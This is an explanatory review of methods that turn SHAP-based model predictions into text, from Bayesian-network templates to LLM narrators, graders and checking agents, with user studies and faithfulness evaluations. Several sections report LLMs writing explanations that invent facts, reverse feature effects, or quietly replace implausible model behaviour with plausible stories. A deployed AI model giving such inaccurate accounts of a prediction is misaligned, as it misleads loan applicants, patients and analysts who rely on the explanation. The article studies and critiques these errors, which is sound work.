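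The phrase "even if" caused some of the errors in the hard versions. About half of the participants or more did not tick the features that followed it, although the model had used them. They may have read "even if he is not a heavy smoker" to mean that smoking did not matter. Reiter's sentence about John has the same structure, with "even though he does not have a family history", and some readers might also conclude that the calculator had not used his family history.

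The researchers sorted participants into three groups. One group, with 11 people, clearly preferred single paths. The other two, with 38 people in all, favoured whole trees, though 16 of these people criticised the wording. More than 80% of participants were aged 30 or under, so few had much reason to worry about heart disease. Older patients might have less patience with rules that do not apply to them, or more interest in what would change their result.

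### Traceable but stiff

With any of these programs, a developer can trace a sentence back to a path in the tree, a table in the network or a percentage in the data. This makes mistakes easy to find. In one of Sevilla's examples, the patient does not have bronchitis according to the list of observations, but does according to the explanation. The error could be in either, but anyone who compares them will notice the contradiction. A traceable sentence may still be hard to understand, as "even if" showed, or contain an adverb that is too strong or too weak.

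The rules also apply to a narrow range of models. Sevilla's method needs a network whose variables have separate categories, such as "present" and "absent". Maruf and colleagues could reuse most of their definitions of conflict for other models, but they decide whether a feature had an effect by checking whether it is on the tree's path, and a regression has no path. *Generating Simple, Conservative and Unifying Explanations for Logistic Regression Models* (Maruf, Zukerman and colleagues, 2024), by some of the same researchers, again had to generate explanations for one type of model.

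Stiff wording was a more visible problem. Even the ASIA explanations contain sentences such as "That the patient smokes causes that the patient has lung cancer". For ALARM, a medical monitoring network with 37 variables, the program produced "That VENTLUNG is NORMAL and VENTTUBE is HIGH is evidence that KINKEDTUBE is FALSE." Someone could write a plain description of every variable and value, as Sevilla did for ASIA, but would have to repeat the work for each network. Hennessy and colleagues also note that templates usually use the present tense, which confuses readers when events happened at different times. In a legal example they discuss, jurors find a defendant not guilty and only later learn of his earlier convictions, but the text puts everything in the present tense.

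In 2020, Hennessy and colleagues could not find a collection of texts for training a program to explain Bayesian networks more naturally. Large language models later made such a collection less necessary because they could already write fluently. *Who Are You Explaining To?* (2026) finds that current systems for narrating predictions do little to separate choosing the evidence from wording and checking the text. Sevilla's program, however, chooses and orders its arguments before it writes anything, so a developer could replace only the templates with a language model and check each sentence against the list of arguments.

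## 2023 to 2026: language models that narrate a model's prediction

Templates made Sevilla's explanations easy to trace but stiff. From 2023, researchers increasingly had large language models write the sentences, usually from SHAP values. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) describes the common pipeline:

- A trained model makes a prediction, for example that a loan applicant is a bad risk.
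- A program calculates the SHAP values and ranks the features by size, whether the values are positive or negative.
- The program puts the prediction and the top features into a prompt, with other information such as what each feature means.
- A language model writes a narrative from the prompt.

For John, the prompt would contain his 6% risk, the 2% average and the SHAP values for smoking, age and family history. A language model can turn these into a fluent sentence like the one Reiter wrote about him, but it could also add that smoking has scarred John's lungs. That may be true, but the SHAP values don't support it. *How good is my story?* (2024) separates claims one can check against the SHAP values from assumptions like this one.

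The developer of a template program knows every kind of sentence it can produce, but a developer who uses a language model has to restrict what it writes or check the text afterwards.

### Templates or free text

*Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) presents a system that avoids the problem by using a language model only to interpret questions. Users ask about a model in ordinary English, for example how important body mass index (BMI) is for predicting diabetes in people over 30. T5, a language model further trained for this task, translates the question into commands that select the people over 30 and rank BMI among the features. The system runs the commands and inserts the results into a template, reporting in this example that BMI has an average rank of 2.86 out of eight features.

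The templates stop the system from inventing information. T5 can still misread a question, and the user then gets a correct answer to a different one. The largest version of T5 produced exactly the intended commands for 64% to 77% of test questions, depending on the dataset. The answers repeat conditions such as "age greater than 30", so the user has a chance to notice a misreading. But they don't link the results into an argument, so she has to work out what a rank of 2.86 means for a patient.

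*Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models* (Martens, Hinns and colleagues, 2023) instead had GPT-4 write the whole text. The prompt described the dataset, explained how SHAP works and included a table of the features with their SHAP values. It also gave the prediction and whether it was correct, which a bank would not know when deciding on a loan. GPT-4 had to write a plausible, fluent story about why the model could have made this prediction, using the features with the largest SHAP values. The story could be no longer than eight sentences and had to end with a summary.

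One of the resulting stories is about a 27-year-old man whose loan application the model rejected. GPT-4 correctly named his overdrawn account as the largest factor against him. But it wrote that he lived in his own house, although according to the data he rented, and it called savings of less than 100 Deutschmarks "significant". The applicant would notice the first mistake, but a bank employee who read only the story would probably miss it, because nothing in the sentence sounds wrong.

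### What readers preferred

Martens and colleagues showed such stories to 66 members of the public and 36 data scientists. The public found them convincing in 93.2% of cases and the data scientists in 77.8%. The data scientists also said whether the stories would help them and whether they would help a general audience:

| | Public | Data scientists, for themselves | Data scientists, for a general audience |
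|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to interpret | 92.4% | 61.1% | 91.7% |
| More confident in understanding the prediction | 79.7% | 38.9% | 91.7% |
| Faster to understand | 87.5% | 44.4% | 88.9% |
| Likely to use | 92.2% | 61.1% | 83.3% |

The public saw the applicant's or student's features but not the SHAP values, so they could not check whether a story described the model correctly. The data scientists had the SHAP values, and five of them objected that the stories made assumptions that were not necessarily correct. Their training may also have made them more critical, so access to the SHAP values may not explain the whole difference between the groups.

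Another survey shows that a story can be convincing even when it is based on little information about the model. Martens and colleagues showed 82 people photographs that an image classifier had labelled wrongly, such as a lighthouse labelled as a missile. In each photograph, a program had found a part that changed the label when blurred, such as a cloud in the lighthouse picture. Participants wrote their own explanation of the mistake and then compared it with GPT-4's.

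When GPT-4 was told about the cloud, it suggested that the cloud looked like a missile's trail. About 75% of respondents found stories of this kind at least as convincing as their own. When GPT-4 was given only a description of the picture and the wrong label, it attributed the error to the lighthouse's long shape. Such stories still convinced about 67% of respondents, even though GPT-4 had no information about what had affected the classifier.

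### What readers understood

In their last survey, Martens and colleagues tested comprehension. Sixty-eight people took the role of a bank employee and answered four questions about credit decisions, once with a GPT-4 story and once with a SHAP plot.

| Task | With story | With SHAP plot |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the best one-sentence summary of the reasons | 83.8% | 33.8% |
| Predict the effect of changing two features | 64.7% | 48.5% |
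| Choose the statement that matches the explanation | 67.6% | 61.7% |
| Make the same credit decision as the model | 44.1% | 44.1% |

Only the first two differences were statistically significant. The largest difference came from a question that favored the stories, because every story had to end with a summary. Each question also used a different applicant for the story and the plot, and one may have been easier to understand than the other. The much smaller improvement in predicting the effect of changes is better evidence of understanding.

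The last task measured only agreement with the model. A person who disagreed could have been right, so the survey cannot show whether stories lead to better credit decisions.

About 72% of participants preferred the stories for speed, but on average people took 10.6% longer to answer with a story than with a plot. Martens and colleagues argue that the extra time was useful, because people who spent longer on a story were more accurate. For plots, the estimated benefit per second was almost the same but not statistically significant.

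Slack and colleagues measured performance as well as preference. They recruited 45 healthcare workers, nearly all without experience of machine learning, and 13 machine learning professionals. Everyone answered ten questions about a diabetes model, five with TalkToModel and five with a dashboard of charts and menus. One question was whether glucose mattered more than age for a particular patient.

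| | Healthcare workers, dashboard | Healthcare workers, TalkToModel | Professionals, dashboard | Professionals, TalkToModel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 74.7% | 86.2% | 73.8% | 93.9% |
| Correct, of those answered | 66.1% | 91.8% | 62.5% | 100% |

Counting unanswered questions as failures, the healthcare workers got about 79% right with TalkToModel and 49% with the dashboard. Their median time per question was 76 seconds with TalkToModel and 159 with the dashboard. In future, 73% of the healthcare workers would rather use TalkToModel, but only 54% of the professionals would, even though they correctly answered every question they completed with it. One professional explained that they would almost always rather look at the data than get an answer within seconds.

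This is strong evidence that people could find facts about the model more easily, but weaker evidence for explaining things in sentences, because the dashboard was hard to navigate. Nearly half of the healthcare workers' mistakes with the dashboard came from two questions about the most important features. To answer them, the workers had to open the right tab, select a patient and sort the features. A dashboard that showed the ranking immediately might have removed much of the difference.

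Later papers have not clearly distinguished preference from understanding. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* says the GPT-4 stories improved comprehension among both lay users and domain experts. But only members of the public took the comprehension test, and Martens and colleagues say they did not specifically recruit domain experts.

### Explingo's narrator and grader

A developer cannot ask people to check every narrative, so *Explingo* (Zytek, Pido and colleagues, 2024) uses GPT-4o both to write narratives and, with separate prompts, to grade them. In a house-price example, GPT-4o receives the living area, 2,090 square feet, and its SHAP value, +$16,382. It writes that the living space "increases the predicted house price by about $16,400".

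The grader scores four qualities:

- Accuracy is 1 if every value and direction in the text matches the SHAP explanation, and 0 otherwise. A text can leave features out and still be accurate.
- Completeness is 2 if the text gives every supplied feature with its value and direction, 1 if it mentions every feature but omits some of these details, and 0 if it omits a feature.
- Fluency, from 0 to 4, measures how closely the style matches sample narratives that a person wrote.
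- Conciseness, also from 0 to 4, depends only on length.

A simple program calculates conciseness. If a text has L words, the explanation has F features and the developer allows m words per feature, the score for a text between one and two times the allowed length is

conciseness = 4 × (2 − L / (F × m))

Shorter texts score 4 and longer ones score 0. With two features and 15 words for each, a 45-word text would score 2. Zytek and colleagues then rescaled accuracy and completeness so that each quality counted for up to four points.

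The narrator can imitate a house style if its prompt contains examples. Zytek and colleagues compared hand-written examples with "bootstrapped" ones, which GPT-4o generated from the hand-written ones. They used a bootstrapped example only if the grader gave it full marks for accuracy, completeness and fluency and at least 3.5 for conciseness.

| Examples in the prompt | Accuracy | Completeness | Fluency | Conciseness | Total |
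|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.00 | 4.00 | 2.47 | 0.85 | 11.32 |
| 1 hand-written | 3.29 | 3.51 | 3.62 | 3.75 | 14.17 |
| 5 hand-written | 3.11 | 3.29 | 3.64 | 3.67 | 13.71 |
| 1 hand-written, 3 bootstrapped | 3.80 | 3.80 | 3.70 | 3.73 | 15.03 |
| 5 hand-written, 5 bootstrapped | 3.38 | 3.42 | 3.91 | 3.98 | 14.69 |

Zytek and colleagues conclude that examples improve style but slightly reduce correctness, and that one hand-written example with a few bootstrapped ones works best. The published figures make this ranking doubtful. Zytek and colleagues also list scores on each of the nine datasets for the two best settings, and the average total is about 14.4, not the reported 15.0. That would put both settings slightly below those that combined three or five hand-written examples with bootstrapped ones.

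The size of the drop in accuracy is also uncertain, because the grader made mistakes. It gave every narrative in one dataset about PDF files zero for accuracy. Zytek and colleagues suspect the cause was phrases such as "the larger file size", since the grader had no information about what size was normal. It also marked as wrong a correct statement that, according to the model, a mushroom's broad gills and lack of odour made it more likely to be poisonous. Without examples, the narrator mostly repeated exact numbers, which were easier to check. Some of the apparent drop in accuracy may therefore come from the grader misjudging comparative words.

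The grader agreed with human labels of accuracy on 48 of 50 test narratives. But the researchers had adjusted its prompt until it did well on those same narratives, so agreement would probably be lower on new ones. They propose using the grader as a safeguard that replaces low-scoring narratives with a chart, but this might hide good explanations as well as bad ones.

No readers rated or used the narratives in these experiments. One version of GPT-4o wrote them, and a grader built on the same model scored them.

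### Checking and revising for an audience

A low score can also lead to a new draft. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) uses agents, language models with separate tasks, to write, check and revise a narrative. According to the paper, few systems for narrating predictions work this way.

*Who Are You Explaining To?* describes XstrAI, which also adapts each explanation to a patient, a clinician or a data scientist. It starts from a fixed record of the case, including the prediction, the SHAP values and limits on what the text may claim. One agent plans the order, tone and level of detail for the chosen reader. Another writes the text from the record and the plan, and a third reviews it. The reviewer can return the draft to the planner or the writer at most twice. The planner and writer used Qwen3.6, and the reviewer used Gemma 4.

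In one case, a draft for a patient listed hypertension and gender among the reasons the model predicted a stroke. Both had negative SHAP values, so they lowered the predicted risk. The reviewer told the writer to separate the features that raised the risk from those that lowered it.

Reordering features for an audience can also change what readers conclude. In the patient texts, XstrAI placed features that a patient might be able to change, such as BMI, an average of 0.62 places higher than their SHAP ranking. This may help someone who wants to know what to do, but a patient who reads about BMI first may assume that it counted for more than her age, even if age has the higher SHAP ranking.

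Three other language models ranked the narratives from XstrAI and the alternatives. XstrAI came first for clinicians and patients, but for data scientists it came behind two versions of a single prompt that simply named the audience. In these rankings, splitting the work between agents did not always help.

Fifteen people, five for each audience, also rated XstrAI's texts from 1 to 5. Members of the public rated the patient version 4.2 for understanding what influenced the prediction, 3.5 for usefulness and 3.0 for trust. Clinicians rated their version 4.7, 4.3 and 4.1 on the same measures. None of the fifteen saw the alternatives, so the survey cannot show whether the planning and reviewing improved the texts. The public's neutral score for trust might be appropriate, because the diabetes model was right only 68% of the time.

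### Who scored NEURON

The comparison in Chandrasekaran, Zikos and colleagues' *NEURON* (2026) looks much more decisive, but its scores came from a language model, gpt-oss:20b. NEURON predicts whether intensive-care patients with acute heart failure will die in hospital, and explains each prediction. Its narratives scored 0.793 for sensemaking, compared with 0.270 for a text version of the SHAP output. Chandrasekaran and colleagues call this measure "human-aligned", although no person gave the scores.

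A different model, qwen2.5:14b-instruct, wrote the narratives. To limit fabricated details, ordinary code first wrote out the patient's values and the features that had most affected the prediction. The language model received this text along with the patient's clinical notes, related medical concepts and a table of clinical thresholds.

The sensemaking criteria favoured the narratives. gpt-oss:20b rated whether an explanation identified the important features, organised them and built "an interpretive narrative". A list of SHAP values does not build a narrative, though a clinician might still find it useful. The narratives also contained information from the notes and the table, so their higher score may partly reflect this extra content. The judge scored the two almost equally for faithfulness, at 0.761 for the narratives and 0.753 for SHAP.

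The scores are averages over 30 runs, but every run used the same patient's data and SHAP values. The runs therefore show how much the output varied for that patient, not how well the system would explain predictions for others.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues acknowledge the language model added unsupported information despite strict instructions. A smaller model they tried, gemma3:4b, sometimes wrote that a patient was receiving the heart drugs dobutamine and dopamine when the record showed otherwise. They plan to test the system with clinicians next.

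### Money mules at a Singapore bank

Some language models already write explanations that people must act on. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at OCBC, a bank in Singapore, that identifies likely money mules (people whose bank accounts criminals use to move stolen money) and explains to three analysts why it flagged them. The system scores between 20,000 and 30,000 cases a week, and the analysts can investigate about 100 of them. An earlier version showed the analysts SHAP charts, which took too long to interpret.

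The classifier uses 280 features, such as the number of people who have sent a customer money. For each alert, the prompt contains only the ten features with the largest SHAP values, whether they raise or lower the risk. This keeps the text short but can leave out a lot, since even the top 15 features accounted for only about 46% of the total size of the SHAP values, averaged over 400 customers.

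The language model must list red flags in a fixed format, with a reason for each and the features that support it. It may use only the ten features and must not speculate. Zhang and colleagues tested three language models with these instructions on 20 alerts. Evaluators scored each text from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written it.

| | GPT-OSS-120B | Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
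| Factual accuracy | 4.20 | 3.65 | 2.55 |
| Plausibility as signs of a money mule | 3.50 | 3.35 | 2.75 |
| Completeness | 2.90 | 3.30 | 2.80 |
| Ready for use in an analyst's report | 3.35 | 3.35 | 2.60 |
| Seconds per alert | 5.7 | 20.2 | 40.4 |

The bank chose GPT-OSS-120B, which was the most accurate and the fastest. Despite the instructions, all three models exaggerated SHAP values, occasionally by a factor of ten, and misinterpreted the ratio of money coming in to money going out. Zhang and colleagues responded with stricter prompts and periodic human review of the texts.

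After the new system replaced the bank's rules, the share of alerts that analysts confirmed rose from 61% to 89%, and monthly alerts rose from 211 to 302. These figures mainly reflect a better classifier. Zhang and colleagues did not compare analysts' decisions with and without the narratives, but the analysts reported that the narratives made alerts easier to sort and helped them judge quickly whether a prediction was plausible.

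One published narrative shows why a quick judgement could be risky. It says that "the entity has been around for a considerable time (over 32 years)" and suggests that someone may be using established accounts for crime. The 32 years may be the customer's age, since the classifier's most important feature overall is the number of days since birth. The analyst confirmed the alert, so any mistake did no harm in this case.

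All 20 alerts in the test also involved confirmed mules, so the test didn't show how the narratives describe innocent customers, for whom a persuasive list of red flags would do the most damage. The prompt includes the features that lowered the risk, but its instructions cover only signs of suspicion, even though an analyst deciding whether to clear a customer needs the evidence on both sides.

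## 2024 to 2026: tests of whether the text matches the model and forms a narrative

A model has classified a 22-year-old woman as a good credit risk. She rents her home and wants to repay her loan over 24 months. Cedro and Martens (2026), in *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations*, use her case, from the German Credit dataset, to compare texts that different methods produced from the same SHAP values. The values for the size of the loan, her age, renting, the length of the loan and her sex add up to a small negative number:

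0.13 − 0.12 − 0.04 − 0.03 − 0.03 = −0.09

Cedro and Martens do not say beside the texts whether a positive value points towards good or bad risk. But the total fits a "good risk" prediction if positive values point towards bad risk, and a sample narrative elsewhere in the paper uses the same convention. On that reading, the size of the loan counted against her, while her youth and her rented home counted in her favour.

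GPT-4.1 wrote five of the texts, four of which are several sentences long. Two of those four came from versions of Explingo's prompt and two from versions of the prompt for XAIstories, the method behind the GPT-4 stories that Martens and colleagues tested on readers. One version of each prompt also contained rules for writing a narrative.

| Source | Large loan | Aged 22 | Renting |
|---|---|---|---|
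| SHAP values | towards bad | towards good | towards good |
| Explingo, no examples | towards bad | towards bad | towards bad |
| Explingo with rules | towards bad | towards good | towards bad |
| XAIstories | towards good | towards bad | towards bad |
| XAIstories with rules | towards bad | towards bad | towards bad |

All four texts reverse the effect of renting, and three reverse the effect of age. The XAIstories rows required some interpretation, because those texts imply a direction more often than they state one. Still, the texts contradict each other on the effects of her age and the loan size, so some must be wrong whatever a positive value means.

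The texts also contain reasons that are not in the numbers. XAIstories suggests that the large loan "may signal confidence in repayment ability" and that the model gave more weight to financial details than to personal ones, although age had the second-largest value. With the extra rules, its text ends with the speculation that "responsible young renters can still be reliable borrowers", but nothing in the data describes her as responsible.

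Templates did not solve the problem either. TalkToModel's template copies every sign correctly, but it reports a prediction of good credit risk and then states that the credit amount "has a positive influence on the prediction". The applicant would conclude that asking for a large loan had helped her. The fifth GPT-4.1 text, a single sentence generated with Explingo's original prompt, states that the amount increases "the predicted value" and the other features decrease it. This is correct but useless to someone who does not know that the value measures bad risk.

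*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) finds similar errors in a second loan case. It checks one generated text against the combined SHAP and LIME attributions in its prompt. The text says that the borrower's age, income and plan to use the loan for a business venture all raised the risk, but in the attributions all three lowered it. Of the text's four checkable claims, only the one about home ownership was correct. The text also omits the size of the loan, which mattered more than the venture. The paper notes that this fluent and suitably cautious text would pass a casual review.

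### Extracting rank, sign and value

Two bad cases cannot show how often such errors occur. To count them, *How good is my story?* uses a second language model that extracts each feature's claims from a finished narrative:

- Its rank, meaning its place in the order of importance.
- Its sign, meaning whether it raised or lowered the prediction.
- Its value, if the narrative mentions one.
- Any assumption about why it had this effect.

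An ordinary program compares the first three with the source table. In one of the paper's examples, a narrative explains why a model predicted that a football team would win a "man of the match" award. The narrative lists the team's two goals first and describes them as helping, and both claims match the table. It also describes scoring as a key factor in a team's performance. The table has no information about this, so the extractor records the claim as an assumption.

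For each property, accuracy is the share of extracted claims that match:

accuracy = matching claims / claims extracted

The Explingo text with rules, for example, would get 60% for sign because it gives the right direction for loan size, age and sex, but the wrong one for renting and loan length. Its rank accuracy would be 100%, since it discusses the five features in the right order.

The researchers first tested the extractor, GPT-4o. They generated 60 narratives from tables after shuffling the SHAP values among the features, and the check flagged all 60. It also flagged 8 of 60 narratives that the researchers had written themselves. Seven of these 8 were wrong or ambiguous, leaving one false alarm. But a shuffled table probably puts several errors into a narrative, so this test does not show how reliably the check finds a single reversed sign.

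They then compared four language models with the human writers. Each wrote about the same 60 predictions, 20 from each of three datasets, and covered the four most important features. The ranges come from four repeated runs:

| Writer | Rank correct | Sign correct | Value correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90–98% | 98–99% | 96–99% |
| Llama 3 70B | 82–83% | 96% | 99–100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88–91% | 98–99% | 98% |
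| Mistral Large | 84–87% | 98–100% | 98–99% |
| People | 94–97% | 97–98% | 93–95% |

The language models were about as accurate as people on signs and slightly more accurate on values. Rank accuracy looks worse partly because swapping two features counts as two errors. Even with 98% accuracy on signs, about 8% of narratives with four features would contain at least one reversed sign if errors were independent.

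Sign accuracy depended heavily on the prompt, falling to between 77% and 92% with a shorter prompt that contained the same data but fewer instructions. The long prompt also included an instruction to describe every effect relative to the same outcome, so that a positive value could not be read in two ways. The rules that Cedro and Martens print for XAIstories contain no such instruction, which may explain some of the reversals in the woman's case.

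### When the numbers look wrong

In another experiment, the researchers reversed every sign in the table and the order of the features, without telling the language models. Depending on the model, between 15% and 31% of the signs still matched the original ones, whereas a model that followed the new table would have matched almost none. The language models had apparently changed some implausible effects back into plausible ones. In the data on school students, they did this most often with the number of classes a student had already failed, which is hard to present as a reason to expect a pass.

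This is a serious fault because a model has sometimes learned something strange, and the explanation needs to report it. If the credit model favours 22-year-old renters, a bank employee should find out and ask why. A writer that substitutes the usual view of young renters hides this from the employee. Most of the errors in the woman's case are of this kind, since lenders more often treat youth and renting as risks.

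The experiment probably overstates how often this happens in practice, because it made every sign wrong at once. But *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* finds plausible but false statements with ordinary SHAP tables too. Five language models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, explained unfavourable decisions about credit, education and employment. Some feature values triggered false statements more often than others, and these values were more common in some social groups. For instance, if renters are mostly young, a language model that tends to misreport the effect of renting will give young applicants worse explanations, even when it has no information about their age.

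A more faithful language model removed these differences in accuracy, but not the differences in how much the narratives explained or how negative they sounded. These remaining differences arose when the prompt disclosed a protected attribute such as sex or race, and withholding the attribute mostly removed them. A developer who checks only rank, sign and value would miss them.

Comparing narratives with human-written texts was much worse at finding reversed signs. *How good is my story?* also measured similarity with an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers that a program can compare. On a scale where 1 is identical, correct narratives scored 0.92 to 0.93 against the human version. Narratives from the reversed tables scored at most 0.011 lower. A text with every effect reversed still mentions the same features in much the same words.

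### Checking the added assumptions

Extraction cannot settle whether an assumption is reasonable, because the source table has nothing to compare it with. The researchers tried perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model. If the model gives the N words of a text the probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

If every word has a probability of 1/15, the perplexity is 15, though in practice the model works with words and parts of words. An unreasonable claim should have higher perplexity than a reasonable one, and "Exercise is unhealthy" did have almost three times the perplexity of "Exercise is healthy".

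The researchers then rewrote 47 assumptions by hand to make them less reasonable, and perplexity rose for all but five. Narratives from reversed tables should also have contained stranger assumptions, but the perplexity of their assumptions fell for Llama and Mistral. The researchers suspect that language models produce plausible wording when they have to justify an odd effect, while their own rewrites were blunt contradictions. Perplexity therefore missed the unreasonable assumptions that sounded most natural, which readers are also least likely to question.

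### Sending errors back to the writer

The extraction check runs automatically, so a program can use it before anyone reads the text. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* sends the errors back to the language model that wrote the narrative and asks for a new version. One draft about a student said he went out five times instead of four, reversed the effect of his weekend drinking and swapped the importance of two features. The check reports each feature that has an error and the type of error. In some versions of the system, a critic also supplies the correction.

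He and Martens tested this with five language models, including GPT-5, on five datasets. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best. After three rounds, 90% fewer of its narratives contained an error, and it achieved this with the simplest design, which had no critic. Designs with extra agents that commented on style and coherence did not improve faithfulness for every model.

A narrative counts as faithful, and revision stops, once it passes this same check, so an error that the extractor misses stays in the text. The check also depends on the SHAP values describing the model correctly. Within those limits, this is the most practical of the tests because it locates a specific mistake that the writer can correct. It does not measure whether the corrected text is a narrative or just an accurate list.

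### Seven scores for narrative quality

To measure that difference, Cedro and Martens took four properties of a narrative from linguistics and social science: a continuous structure, cause and effect, fluency and varied vocabulary. They turned these into seven automatic scores, all relying on perplexity.

One score, the Continuous Structure Rate, tests whether the order of the sentences matters. A program shuffles the sentences and measures how much the perplexity rises:

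rate = (shuffled perplexity − original perplexity) / original perplexity

Shuffling raised the perplexity of the sample narrative about the woman's loan from 15.10 to 22.89, a rate of 0.52. It raised the perplexity of a plain list of her SHAP values from 4.65 to 6.49, a rate of 0.40. The narrative depends more on its order, as it should, but the gap is small and comes from a single random shuffle. Even a list has some order, since "the second most important feature" belongs after the first.

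Another score is based on how quickly a text becomes predictable. The program calculates the perplexity of the first sentence, then of the first two together, and so on to the end:

| Sentences included | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrative | 117.86 | 30.26 | 17.79 | 18.46 | 20.97 | 15.10 |
| List | 491.33 | 65.44 | 17.75 | 9.27 | 6.27 | 4.65 |

It fits a curve to these numbers:

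perplexity after x sentences = A × r^x + C

C is the level at which the curve flattens out, and A sets how far above that level it starts. A smaller r means a faster fall. Cedro and Martens expect a coherent story to have a small r, because each sentence prepares the reader for the next. However, r was 0.15 for the narrative and 0.13 for the list, so the list scores better on r alone. They attribute the list's lower r to repetition, and divide r by the square of the share of word pairs that are distinct, which was 0.92 for the narrative and 0.62 for the list. After this adjustment the narrative scores better (0.18 against 0.33, where lower is better), entirely because its wording is more varied.

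Four more scores divide the same r by the square of something else: the share of connectives, of cause-effect words such as "therefore", of different words, or of verbs. The seventh, the Fluency-Diversity Rate, combines word pairs with perplexity:

rate = (share of distinct word pairs)² / ln(perplexity)

Since five of the seven scores depend on r, agreement between them is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

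### Did the scores separate stories from lists?

Cedro and Martens applied the scores to seven methods: TalkToModel, a version of it that gives each feature its own sentence, three versions of Explingo and two of XAIstories. Each method explained 30 predictions from each of six datasets, which covered reoffending, credit, strokes, diabetes, football and school results. GPT-4.1 wrote every text that did not come from a template. The two XAIstories versions had the best average ranks. Cedro and Martens conclude that their scores separate narratives from descriptions more reliably than standard measures do.

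The detailed results are less convincing. TalkToModel and the original Explingo write a single sentence, so scores that require shuffling sentences or fitting a curve cannot be computed for them. Cedro and Martens ranked them joint last wherever a score was missing. As a result, splitting TalkToModel's sentence into several significantly improved its rank for connectives and verbs, although the content hardly changed.

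The fairer comparison is between XAIstories and the list with several sentences. They differed significantly on only one of the seven scores, the Fluency-Diversity Rate. With six datasets, the statistical test could detect only large differences, so it may have missed smaller real ones. But some results also favored the list. On the reoffending data, shuffling raised the perplexity of the list by 15% and of the XAIstories texts by 13%. On German Credit, the list had the best score for the decay curve with distinct word pairs, and for the versions with connectives and verbs.

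No people rated the texts or answered questions about them. Cedro and Martens acknowledge this and suggest testing whether higher scores correlate with better understanding and decisions. Until someone tests this, a high score shows only that a text has features that linguists associate with narratives.

### A meaningless text that scores well

To show that standard measures are inadequate, Cedro and Martens wrote a text that explains nothing, including the line "the outcome is what it is, because the model made a prediction". This text did about as well as their sample narrative on most standard measures. They do not report its results on the seven new scores in the paper or its appendices, but the published formulas are enough to calculate two of them.

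| Measure | Sample narrative | Meaningless text |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct word pairs (higher is better) | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Different words (higher is better) | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Verbs (higher is better) | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Connectives (higher is better) | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Perplexity (lower is better) | 15.10 | 17.37 |
| Fluency-Diversity Rate (higher is better) | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Cause-effect score (lower is better) | 223 | under 84 |

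The meaningless text has a Fluency-Diversity Rate of 0.94² / ln 17.37 = 0.31, the same as the narrative's. This rate was also the only score on which XAIstories differed significantly from the list with several sentences.

The text has 64 words and seven of the listed markers: "therefore", "because", "as a result", "since", "consequently", "so" and "thus". Its cause-effect score is r / (7/64)², or about 84 times r. Since r is always below 1, the score is below 84, far better than the narrative's 223. The text would also score better than the narrative on verbs for any r below 0.5.

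The shuffling test or the original decay score might still expose it, but those results are missing. The two known scores show that some of the new measures share the weakness Cedro and Martens found in the old ones, since counting the word "because" does not show whether a reason follows it.

None of the seven scores uses the SHAP values either. If someone corrected "renting raised her risk" to "renting lowered her risk", the scores would hardly change. A developer who chose a method by these scores alone could pick one that writes coherent narratives with the wrong reasons, so she would also need the extraction check.

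### Causes of a prediction and causes of default

Cedro and Martens also turned the four properties into rules for language models. One rule requires a narrative to "explicitly identify the underlying cause-effect mechanisms" behind a prediction. This rule is the most disputed part of their approach, because SHAP values describe how a model's output differs from its average, not what makes people repay loans.

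*Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists three kinds of claim that have appeared in published papers:

- A feature caused the prediction.
- Raising the feature by one unit would change the prediction by its attribution.
- One feature matters more than another for the underlying phenomenon, such as loan default.

According to the paper, no standard attribution method supports any of these without strong additional assumptions. It cites work by Janzing and colleagues in which some attributions have a causal meaning if the model approximates the real relationships fairly well and the user has correctly specified which variables affect which others. People who narrate an ordinary SHAP table have rarely specified these effects.

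Cedro and Martens answer that a list of contributions does not explain anything. They quote the philosopher Wesley Salmon, who argued that merely reciting earlier events may have no explanatory value, and that a narrative must include events that are causally relevant to the outcome. Their rule concerns why the system made its prediction, not why borrowers default. An applicant who reads "+0.13 for credit amount" still has to work out what it means for her, and a sentence with "because" makes that easier.

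This is a reasonable defence of sentences about the model. A model's inputs determine its output, and "the model counted her age in her favour" is close to what the SHAP value supports. The sample narrative gives the direction of every effect correctly, but it goes too far when it describes the model as starting with the size of the loan and then turning to her age. SHAP averages over all possible orders of the inputs, so the values contain no such sequence.

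The defence does not cover the reasons that language models add from general knowledge. XAIstories prompts the language model to suggest why a feature had its effect and to "introduce external knowledge". *How good is my story?* also asked its narrators for such suggestions, and treats them as a matter of plausibility, separate from faithfulness. Researchers can therefore score the two parts differently, but the applicant reads both in one paragraph and cannot tell which part came from the model being explained.

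The credit model in this comparison had an AUC of 0.67 on new cases, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. It may favour young renters because of a quirk in 1,000 old records. The suggestion that responsible young renters are reliable borrowers makes this possible quirk look like a sensible policy, and gives the reader less reason to doubt it.

*Who Are You Explaining To?* takes the opposite approach to XAIstories. It restricts causal claims and claims about diagnosis or treatment, and its reviewer checks that each text describes the model's behaviour and not the cause of a disease. The drawback is that a patient who wants to know why BMI matters must ask someone else. That seems acceptable for a medical or credit decision, at least until a program can check the added reasons as reliably as it checks signs. A writer could still relate the features with "even though" and "however",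 since using those words correctly requires only the signs and sizes of the values.

### Language models' accounts of their own financial predictions

In all these cases, one system made the prediction and another wrote about it. A language model can also make the prediction itself, from a row of financial data in its prompt. Researchers can then calculate SHAP values for the language model by changing the inputs many times and recording its answers. They can compare these values with the model's own explanation of its prediction.

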